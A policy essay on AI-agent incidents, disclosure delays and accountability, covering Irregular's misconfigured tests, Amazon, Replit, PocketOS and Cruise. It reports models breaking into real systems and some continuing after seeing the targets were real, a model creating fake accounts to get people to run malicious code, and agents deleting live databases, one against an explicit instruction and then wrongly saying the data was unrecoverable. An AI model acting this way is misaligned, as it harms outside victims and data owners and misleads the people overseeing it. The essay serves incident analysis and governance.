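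Customers had more use for the information. A business choosing a model for security work in early September could read about break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but would have found nothing comparable about Google's. It might reasonably have concluded that Gemini was the safest choice. Late disclosure by one company therefore puts more open competitors at a disadvantage and makes them less likely to be open next time.

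Other developers may need the news most. OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search at Anthropic that also exposed the fault in Irregular's tests, which led to the discovery or disclosure of the other cases. OpenAI made its disclosure ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began. If it had taken 70 days, like the median company in Manifold's ledger, the disclosure would have come on 19 September, and Irregular could easily have kept testing models with an open internet connection for much of the summer.

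### Good and bad reasons to wait

Companies have good reasons to wait before disclosing an incident. Early accounts can be wrong, and Anthropic had to revise its explanation of its own break-ins within weeks. Announcing a weakness before fixing it may also help attackers. Hal Lonas, technology chief of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but he accepts that a company needs time to fix the weakness first. Jack Nelson, security chief of the software company Ivanti, thinks companies should often warn their software's users before telling the public.

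Nelson's suggestion is sensible because victims and the public need different things. Even an incomplete warning on the first day helps a victim, who can fix the vulnerability and check whether anyone else has exploited it. OpenAI's wish to establish the facts was a reason to delay a public report, but a weak reason to leave the operator of a government portal uninformed for up to 40 days. The public can usually wait until the vulnerability is fixed, and doesn't need to know the victim's name. One of the sites that models attacked in Irregular's tests lacked common security measures, so naming it early could have attracted more intruders.

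By this standard, Google treated the victims better than the public, since it made sure that the three companies knew. Irregular says it had fixed the fault before the first developer's disclosure on 30 July. If so, the need for repairs could not justify keeping the public uninformed for seven more weeks, and Google didn't claim that it did. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended.

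This is a strange reason, because Gemini had already entered the companies' systems when it stopped, and the barrier that should have kept it off the internet had failed completely. Google does deserve credit if Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real.

A developer also doesn't have to publish everything at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes separate recommendations for what an incident report should include and what a company should keep for investigators who ask for it. With a similar division, a developer could quickly publish the date, the model and the damage, and withhold anything that would help an attacker. Naming the model takes no investigation, yet only about one disclosure in eight in Manifold's ledger gives the exact version.

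The UK AI Security Institute has shown that fuller reports are possible. Its August report on its own tests named the models and gave the number and nature of the incidents and the times they were detected, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The institute is a government body with no product to sell, which presumably made this easier.

### Irregular's account

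Irregular has about 35 employees and tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. It typically runs thousands of simulations before a release and delivers the results in two or three days. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains the case in which a fictional company turned out to share its name with a real website. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates that explanation to 14 August.

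The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data. Irregular gave the model the fictional company's name and the target's internal addresses. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it went to the real website because internet access was on by mistake. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made the incidents hard to spot in logs full of simulated attacks. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured and that the company corrected this the same day. The fault had gone unnoticed since at least May.

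On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem went beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A week later it wrote that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks, although Irregular had told the affected developers in late July. Irregular also wrote in the report that it had given only "some of the relevant parties" time to finish their disclosures, which is more accurate. A contractor that depends on a few large clients can hardly announce an incident before they do, so Irregular probably withheld the information because its clients had not disclosed it.

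It also gave no total number of incidents and argued that the public cases were "not materially separate". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. He is right, at least from the victims' point of view, since Google's case alone involved three companies.

### What a misconfigured test explains

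Google and Meta attributed their incidents to tests run with Irregular. This explanation is sound but incomplete. It accounts for how the models reached real systems and why four rival developers had such similar incidents within months. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a problem with one supplier largely explains what looked like four developers losing control of their models. On this view, a model that attacks what it believes is a practice target is only doing the exercise it was given.

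But the open connection doesn't explain why a model carried on once it was there. According to The Blaze, four runs of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 came across evidence that the company was real and continued anyway. Google says Gemini stopped. Both models were in tests with the same fault, so the difference must come from the models or the evidence they saw. Adkins seems to accept this, since she said the events show the importance of training models "to act responsibly". By that reasoning, training should also get some of the blame when a model continues.

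Testing can miss behaviour this rare. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a round of 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one such incident. Most rounds would produce none, and a developer could release the model without ever having seen the behaviour. Customers running millions of tasks would see it regularly, unless the product's safeguards or the absence of hacking instructions prevented it.

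Two other cases suggest that a correct configuration would not be enough. The UK institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and Mythos 5 still created fake accounts and tried to get real people to run malicious code. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns against lumping such incidents together, because their causes differ and a company could fix the wrong thing. The institute had also turned off some safeguards to measure the most the model could do, which makes its test weaker evidence about ordinary use. That objection applies less to the Medicare case, where the agent was doing an ordinary search for statistics and nobody had asked it to attack anything, real or fictional.

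If a bad setting was the whole cause of an incident, the developer can correct it in a day and has no reason to delay a release. If the model tends to keep going when it should stop, the developer may need weeks of research and perhaps new training before the next release. Google blamed a bad setting, the explanation that requires less work, and Gemini's reported behaviour supports it better than Claude's would. But outsiders have only Google's word that Gemini stopped. Anthropic has published the record of its Mythos 5 incident, and Google could do the same for Gemini with the victims' names removed.

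## Amazon, Replit and PocketOS: damage at companies that use agents

Amazon also blamed a bad setting when the press linked its coding agent to an outage in its cloud business. It called the outage "user error" because somebody had given the agent's user too much access. This defence is nearly always available when an agent does damage inside a company that uses it, because somebody must have connected the agent to whatever it damaged. It could also apply to two cases in which an agent deleted a live database. One was at a customer of Replit, which sells an agent that builds software, and the other was at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses.

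### The AWS outage of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a coding agent called Kiro and also uses it internally. In mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro change a live system without human intervention, and the agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours and affected customers in parts of mainland China. *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* (Jacobs) attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter.

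Amazon disputed the story in February 2026 and blamed a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that allowed more than it should have. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. That claim therefore rests on anonymous sources, although Amazon had an obvious chance to deny it.

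Three employees also described an earlier outage involving Q Developer, another Amazon coding tool. According to Jacobs, Amazon replied that this incident had not affected any customer-facing service. Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies can be true if an internal system failed and customers noticed nothing, but someone who read only the later statement would probably conclude that nothing had happened.

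The December outage did customers little harm, and Amazon paid for the repair. It then introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have had that much access without peer review, with or without AI. She is probably right, and her criticism supports Amazon's claim that access was at fault. It also means that one of the world's largest cloud companies gave an agent access to a live system without a fairly ordinary safeguard.

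### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March. During the worst, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices and their account information for about six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw the document, and that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting.

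The deletion looks suspicious, but whoever made it may have been correcting a mistake rather than removing an embarrassing fact. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. It also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. Amazon's admission supports the conclusion that an AI tool contributed to one outage, but the claim that AI caused a series of them remains unproven.

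Amazon's account of that outage is hard to follow. The company says that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but also that the cause was "unrelated to AI". Amazon seems to mean that its systems should have prevented one engineer's mistake from spreading so far. That may explain why the damage was so large, but the engineer would not have made this mistake without the advice. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked Amazon for stressing that the AI had not written any bad code. The exposure of internal data at Meta the same month also began when an employee trusted an agent's answer.

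The reported approval rule is also in dispute. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats this but relies on the Financial Times, so it isn't independent confirmation. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, but acknowledges that it updated its internal guidance. The note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, or a rule that some teams already had.

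Treadwell, a manager responsible for keeping the site running, wrote in his note that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and that it would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. Even if the rule never took effect, he evidently thought engineers were making some changes too easily.

These outages were more expensive than the one in December. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists lost orders, lost revenue and damage to Amazon's reputation. Suppose, with invented figures, that shoppers normally spend $60 million an hour on the site and that a fifth of the sales blocked by an outage are lost for good. A six-hour outage would then cost $72 million in sales. Amazon would share that loss with the independent merchants who sell through the site, although they have no say in how Amazon's engineers work.

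### Amazon's targets for using AI

Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their progress closely, according to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026). The company also reportedly steered them towards its own tool, Kiro, when some would have preferred rival tools. An internal ranking called Kirorank scored employees on how much they used Kiro. Amazon shut it down after some employees gave agents pointless tasks to improve their scores, which increased computing costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

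Amazon told staff that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that Amazon closed it because it was easy to cheat and wasted money. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that they were not using AI enough.

The weekly target is harmless in itself, since a developer can meet it by asking one question about a piece of code. The ranking was worse because it rewarded activity whether or not it was useful, and a developer can generate the most activity by leaving agents to work alone. Nobody has shown that the target or the ranking led to the December outage. But a company that presses its engineers to use a tool more is partly responsible for their haste.

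Use of Kiro grew quickly after the incidents. Amazon (2026) said that the number of developers using it more than doubled in the first quarter, when both sets of outages were in the news. In July Amazon said that usage had tripled from one quarter to the next. Amazon sells Kiro and did not give a starting number, so these figures are better evidence that use grew than of how large the business is.

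Amazon also began to give agents more autonomy. In August it released Kiro Crew, a free system that lets developers assign work to several agents and leave them to continue "without active supervision", according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). The work includes investigating outages and moving software between systems. By December, *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) had described how the Kiro team itself works. An engineer who divided their attention equally among 50 agents would have just over a minute an hour for each, so most of the safety has to come from limits set in advance.

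The Kiro team has described one sensible way of setting those limits. It uses an agent to diagnose faults in its live service, and *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. The team can put checks on the remaining 3.1%. In one case the agent diagnosed a fault at night in under 14 minutes, and an engineer then decided what to do. An agent that can only read cannot delete an environment, but the engineer's judgement remains important because the agent can still give bad advice, as the tool that relied on the outdated wiki did.

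### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's agent and posting about it on X. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", promised Lemkin a refund and said the company would investigate. Replit began to separate customers' live databases automatically from the copies used for development, so that an agent's mistake while building an app would damage only a test copy. It also worked on a mode that lets the agent discuss and plan changes but not make them. Before the separation, Lemkin's only protection had been his instruction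 to the agent. Meta's Summer Yue was in a similar position when OpenClaw deleted her email.

Lemkin lost time and had a bad scare, while Replit paid for the refund and the engineering. Replit's business kept growing: Masad had put its revenue run rate at $100 million in June 2025, and the company put it at $150 million in September, when it raised $250 million from investors. This growth suggests that the incident scared away few customers, but it doesn't show that they approved of the response, because sales were already rising very fast before July. Many people use Replit to build prototypes and small internal tools, where losing a database is annoying but not ruinous.

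### PocketOS and its suppliers

PocketOS had more to lose because car-rental businesses relied on its software for their daily work. On 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor's coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, but that volume held the live database.

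Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had used an access token, a kind of digital key, which PocketOS had created for routine work on its web domains. Crane wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could also delete live data. At first, the newest backup he could recover was three months old, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026).

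Crane also published the agent's written confession that it had guessed instead of checking. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution with details that come from the chatbot. The confession is plausible text written after the deletion, and it may not describe why the agent deleted the data. Replit's agent was wrong about something much simpler, whether the data could be restored.

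Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor because Railway's system accepted a destructive command without asking for confirmation. Crane quickly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway later said that it had recovered all the data. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway keeps separate copies of its customers' data elsewhere for disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. PocketOS's customers had to manage without their records until the data was recovered.

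Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway has since added the same delay to the route that the agent used. It also now delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab admits that the token gave more access than the work required, and that Railway's design made the broadest kind of token the easiest to create. Railway plans to make the choice between kinds of token clearer.

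The incident disrupted PocketOS and its customers, and Railway had to recover the data. The customers were rental businesses that had not chosen Cursor, Claude or Railway. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, describes the disruption to these businesses but gives no figure for their losses. Railway has kept investing in agents, with its own assistant and a connection for other companies' agents. Abdelwahab claims that an agent using this connection cannot "go rogue" because its set of tools is fixed. That claim is too strong, because fixed tools limit what an agent can do but don't stop it from using a permitted tool at the wrong moment.

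### What companies gain from agents

Developers can point to strong demand. In August 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profit did not rise.

McKinsey's figures come from an annual survey in which people describe their own companies. Respondents should know whether their company is expanding its use of agents, although "scaling" can cover anything from one department to the whole business. They are less likely to know the effect on profit, because they have to guess what the company would have earned otherwise. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and would presumably have liked to report that the profits were spreading, so its finding on profit is more credible than its finding that adoption rose.

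The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September, compared the effects of AI at different stages of software production. They found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. Comparing these stages is useful because developers can write a lot of code that never reaches anybody. But releases and downloads are imperfect measures, since one release may contain more improvements than another and companies don't offer their internal software for download.

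The gap between coding and releases is about what one would expect if AI speeds up only one part of the job. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent on work such as planning, testing and review. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to about 13 and the whole release takes 77, so a team can produce 30% more releases.

This also gives a manager a reason to skip review. If review takes 20 of those hours, skipping it cuts a release to 57 hours and raises output by about 75% instead of 30%. The accidents that review would have prevented come later, if at all. A company that has promised large savings from AI may therefore be most tempted to remove the step that catches an agent's mistakes. Treadwell's "controlled friction" would instead trade some of the speed for fewer outages.

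Software vendors publish many surveys on these questions. SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, surveyed 1,100 developers and found that 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. The result is plausible. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some of his clients complain of "lazy engineering". But SonarSource benefits if companies worry about unchecked code, and a seller can choose the questions and respondents and leave inconvenient results unpublished. The survey is reasonable evidence that skipping review is common, but its exact percentages deserve little weight.

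Records of what people do are better evidence than their opinions. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees, analysed the activity of 164,000 workers. Roytburg reports that time spent on email and messaging more than doubled after workers adopted AI tools, while uninterrupted work fell by 9%. These workers may have been taking on busier jobs at the same time, so the finding does not show that AI caused the extra messaging. It is still a reason to doubt that faster coding leads directly to savings.

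### When the user is at fault

Amazon's defence is partly correct, because the agent could not have done the damage with narrower permissions. Narrower permissions on PocketOS's token would also have prevented the damage there. Amazon also said that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error, but that an agent made it in this case.

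Both can be right, because an accident can need two causes. The permission made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. Companies often have to give a worker more access than any single task requires, and an employee who burned the files in an archive would not be excused because someone had given them the key. An agent can't be held responsible in the same way, so the people who built it, set its permissions and put it to work have to share the responsibility.

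Agents also reduce how much access is safe to grant. Suppose that a company's engineers, with broad permissions, would accidentally delete something important once in 50 years. The company then introduces agents that take 20 times as many actions and are five times as likely to make this mistake each time. It should now expect two such accidents a year. Even if the agents were exactly as careful as the engineers, it should expect one every two and a half years. Permissions that were safe enough for people have become dangerous without anyone changing them. Calling this a misconfiguration is accurate, but omits that introducing agents made it dangerous.

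Abdelwahab gives another reason to treat agents differently, which is that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He has an interest in this argument, since Railway had accepted the destructive command. But if he is right, products built for agents need protections that companies could reasonably leave out of products used only by engineers.

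Will Madden goes further in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), calling these accidents failures of tools rather than of agents. He says people ought to be able to hand a database to an agent without worrying that it will delete everything. His company, Prisma, makes database tools, so this view suits his business. It also puts too little blame on the makers of agents, because an agent that deletes data to fix a login problem has done something wrong even if a better database would have stopped it. Still, the supplier of a tool is often best placed to prevent the damage. Railway can protect every customer by adding a 48-hour delay once, whereas each customer would otherwise have to discover the danger separately.

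"User error" is a fair explanation if the product made clear how much access the user was granting, a safer choice was just as easy, and the user ignored both. By Railway's own account, PocketOS did not have an equally easy safer choice, although it could have kept an independent backup. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, so user error explains his case even less well. At AWS, Amazon had built the agent, designed the permission system and employed the engineer, so blaming the user only moves the fault from one part of Amazon to another. Blaming the user may still help Amazon sell Kiro, because customers who hear that the permissions were wrong have less reason to doubt the agent.

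All three companies responded by changing their systems, whether or not they also told users to be more careful. These changes show that the companies could reduce the danger fairly cheaply without giving up agents. A delay before deletion is an obvious patch under the decision rule because it costs almost nothing compared with a lost database, and it would have cost just as little before the accident. The changes don't prove that the agents were at fault, since a good engineering team also adds safeguards after a purely human mistake.

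Suppliers may have had too little reason to make such changes earlier. If customers accept that every accident is their own fault, the supplier's share of the harm, λ, is close to zero. Lemkin and Crane raised that share by complaining in public, and each got a reply from a chief executive. A customer with fewer followers might have lost the same data and been referred only to the instructions for setting permissions.

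## Cruise: a company that stopped after losing its permit

Unlike Amazon, Replit and PocketOS's suppliers, the robotaxi company Cruise did not stay in business after its incident. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, lost its California permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Robotaxis are a different technology from software agents, which act on files, accounts and websites rather than driving through traffic. But Cruise's managers also had to decide whether to carry on after an incident, and a government agency had the power to overrule them.

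### The collision and the decision to keep driving

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in central San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The car stopped, then moved again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023).

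Cruise explains that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error also prevented the software from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane. The accident could have been worse, because the software allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet to find a safe place to stop. The car stopped early only because it detected a problem with one of its wheels.

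The next day, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because they thought the fleet's overall safety record did not justify a shutdown. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

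He had some evidence for this, since it was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But the true rate is hard to estimate from a single injury, and could plausibly be anywhere between one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. The fault was also likely to cause harm again if another person ended up under a car in the same way. A month later Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software (Fortune, 2024), so grounding the fleet for a fix might have taken only weeks.

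### What Cruise told officials

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then answer questions. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue". Nobody mentioned that movement in the briefings to the DMV and to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and a poor internet connection disrupted the video.

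Cruise and the DMV disagree about what the DMV saw. According to the DMV's order, the footage ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the whole video, although a forensic check could not establish which version it was. Cruise probably intended to show the whole video. During a tense meeting on 16 October, one employee wrote to another that the DMV had seen the full video but had not noticed the dragging. But an interviewee recalled hearing that a colleague who attended the DMV briefing had said "we dodged a bullet". The DMV eventually learned about the dragging from another government agency.

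Cruise's dealings with journalists are harder to defend. Its staff kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even when senior members of the communications team knew the car had moved again.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The firm interviewed no regulators, and its clients included GM. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The charge concerned a written report that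 left out the dragging, so it doesn't directly contradict the law firm's view of the briefings. A company may also admit more than it believes in order to avoid a trial, but the admission still deserves more weight than a favourable finding by the company's own lawyers.

Cruise was nevertheless quick by the standards of AI developers. NHTSA had the full video the afternoon after the accident, and Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, after a local politician had described it. The median delay in Manifold's ledger of agent incidents is 70 days. Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks the conduct condemned in the report is normal in the technology industry and probably more open than at most large technology companies. The ledger gives this opinion some support.

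### The suspension and the national halt

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless cars, with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both the cars being unsafe and Cruise having misrepresented safety information. The DMV set no end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems to get the permits back. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime.

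The order also suspended the permission Cruise had from a second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to carry passengers without a driver, according to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver.

Cruise then went further than the order required, pausing driverless operations across the country and eventually also the cars that had a human at the wheel. Vogt left the company, as did the chief product officer and the head of communications. Nine more people, including leaders of the legal, government affairs and safety teams, left in December because of the response to the accident. Cruise also made large job cuts.

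Three weeks earlier, Vogt and West had refused to ground the fleet for a software fix. The cars had the same known fault at the time of the national halt, but Cruise had less to lose by stopping because it had already lost its home market. Continuing had also become riskier, since other regulators could follow California. The national halt was legally voluntary, but it is poor evidence that Cruise would have stopped without the order.

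### Fines worth nine hours of spending

The penalties came over the following year.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| CPUC penalty for withholding information | $112,500 |
| NHTSA penalty for incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| Criminal fine | $500,000 |
| Reported settlement with the injured woman | $8 million |

The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days that the company withheld a full account. This was the most the agency could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024). IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* (2024) reports that Cruise had first offered $75,000. The NHTSA figure comes from NHTSA's *Consent Order* and the settlement from SFist (2024).

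The three fines add up to $2.1 million. *General Motors to abandon loss-making Cruise robotaxi venture* (Mondal, 2024) puts Cruise's annual costs at about $2 billion when GM gave up on robotaxis. At that rate, Cruise spent $2.1 million about every nine hours. The fines and the settlement together equal less than two days of spending.

The suspension cost GM far more than the fines. GM kept Cruise running for almost 14 months afterward, which comes to about $2.3 billion at $2 billion a year. Job cuts may have made the true figure lower, and GM would have spent much of the money anyway. Cruise was losing money, so the suspension did not deprive GM of profits, but it delayed any future ones. If even a quarter of the $2.3 billion was wasted, that was more than 250 times the fines.

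### Why GM gave up

GM (2024) announced on 10 December that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The accident contributed to both problems, but GM had other reasons to leave.

Cruise's losses are the most obvious reason GM stopped funding it. Cruise had accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Silicon UK puts GM's total investment at $2.4 billion, while Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts it above $10 billion. The larger figure may include losses that GM covered. Most of the losses probably came before the accident, and GM had tolerated them. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving, according to S&P Global's *General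 Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

The suspension explains why Cruise stopped in October 2023, but not why GM closed the business more than a year later. In June 2024 the CPUC kept the passenger permit suspended and gave no date for its return, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*. If a headline on the car site EVMagz is right, GM still planned at that point to put another $850 million into Cruise to resume testing.

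The effect of lost trust is hard to separate from the effect of the accident, because the DMV learned of the dragging and Cruise's silence about it at the same time. A full account on 3 October might not have saved the permits, since under the order the car's behaviour was sufficient reason for suspension. But it might have helped Cruise get them back sooner, because the DMV would not consider reinstatement until Cruise explained in detail why it had not shared the complete data at first.

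GM also had other work for Cruise's engineers, which made it easier to stop developing robotaxis than it would have been for a company with no other business. GM sells Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system available on more than 20 of its models, and it merged Cruise's technical staff with the team working on such systems.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides a partial test of these explanations. The CPUC authorised Waymo and Cruise to expand in San Francisco in August 2023, and the DMV's order applied only to Cruise, according to KQED. Waymo also had crashes and faced scrutiny from regulators. It was still expanding into more cities when GM left the robotaxi business in December 2024, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. California's rules and the state of the technology therefore did not make the business impossible,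 and Cruise's accident did not stop the whole industry.

Comparing Cruise with Waymo can't isolate the effect of the accident, because Waymo had a richer parent company and did not have to recover from a similar dispute with the DMV. Waymo's progress was also part of the competition that GM complained about, and Cruise could not respond while its cars were off the road. Most likely, years of losses had made GM impatient, and the suspension gave Waymo a lead that looked too expensive to close. If Cruise had been profitable, GM would probably have waited for the permits.

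### What a permit would change for software agents

Competition can give a company a reason to be cautious if it needs a permit to operate. In the decision rule, a company that delays voluntarily may lose customers to rivals (L), which encourages it to hurry. But a company that carries on may also lose customers to rivals if it has an accident and loses its permit.

In the invented example that introduced the rule, delay was worth $1.5 billion to the developer and cost it $3 billion. Suppose serious harm would also lead to a suspension costing the developer $20 billion. Because delay lowers the probability of that harm by 0.1, it is now worth another $2 billion, or $3.5 billion in total, and the developer waits. A $2.1 million fine would add only $210,000 to the value of delay.

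The threat of losing a permit works only if the regulator is willing to use its power and the company believes that it will. In a filing published by San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2023), the city complained that the CPUC had approved the August expansion without safety conditions. By then the CPUC had evidence that driverless cars had obstructed emergency crews more than 50 times. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked for safety requirements, but the decision belonged to the state. The possibility of losing its permits did not make Cruise candid. The company's vice president of global government affairs said she was "so taken aback" when she heard that a suspension might be coming.

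The California DMV banned driverless operation but still allowed tests with a human ready to take over. A similar rule would suit software agents well. A regulator could let a developer keep selling an agent on condition that a person approves every deletion, payment or outgoing message until the developer fixes the fault. Customers would find the agent less convenient, but they could keep using it. The rule would be harder to enforce for an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, because people who have already downloaded a copy can keep running it as they like.

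American developers do not need a comparable permit to train or sell a general-purpose agent, and existing AI laws mostly do not rely on permits. A government that introduced one would also need a way to find out when something had gone wrong. In San Francisco, firefighters freed an injured woman from under the car, and police and journalists knew about the accident within hours. None of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed its models' break-ins. In 2023, companies that ran driverless cars also had to report certain crashes to NHTSA within a day and send an update on the tenth day. A permit for agents would need a similar reporting requirement, and the regulator would probably need access to the developer's records, since Cruise met both deadlines with reports that did not mention that its car had dragged the woman.

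The DMV also had clear authority over the roads where Cruise drove. OpenAI's agents broke into a German coding forum and an Australian health portal, and neither country's government licenses OpenAI's research. Australia could ban sales of a dangerous agent there, but that would not have protected its Medicare portal, because the model that got in was still in training and not on sale anywhere.

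## Proposals for companies to slow down together

Unlike Cruise, developers of software agents have no permit to lose, but they could agree to slow down together. A joint pause would remove the loss to rivals, L in the decision rule. In the summer and autumn of 2026, employees and chief executives of leading developers called for such coordination, and six companies signed an accord at the White House. The six companies have not announced a joint pause.

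### Why two companies both carry on

In the invented example that introduced the decision rule, delaying would cost a developer $1 billion in profit (M) and $2 billion in lost customers (L). Continuing would expose it to $1.5 billion in expected harm, which is its 0.3 share of the $5 billion total. The example now includes one rival with the same figures.

If both pause, neither loses customers, so each loses only $1 billion. If both continue, each loses $1.5 billion in expected harm. A company that continues alone takes $2 billion of business from the other and still bears $1.5 billion in expected harm, so it gains $0.5 billion. The company that paused loses that $2 billion of business plus the $1 billion from pausing, for a total of $3 billion.

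| Result for A, then B ($bn) | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −1, −1 | −3, +0.5 |
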